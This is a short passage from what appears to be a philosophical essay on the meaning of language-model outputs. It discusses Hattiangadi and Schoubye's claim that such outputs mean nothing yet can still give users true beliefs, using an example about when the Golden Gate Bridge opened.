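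Users may not need that comparison either. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs mean anything but accept that people can use them to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. Someone who has found a model reliable about bridges can read "1937" in its output and conclude that the Golden Gate Bridge opened that year. Her belief is true and is about the bridge in San Francisco, whether or not anything inside the model refers to it.
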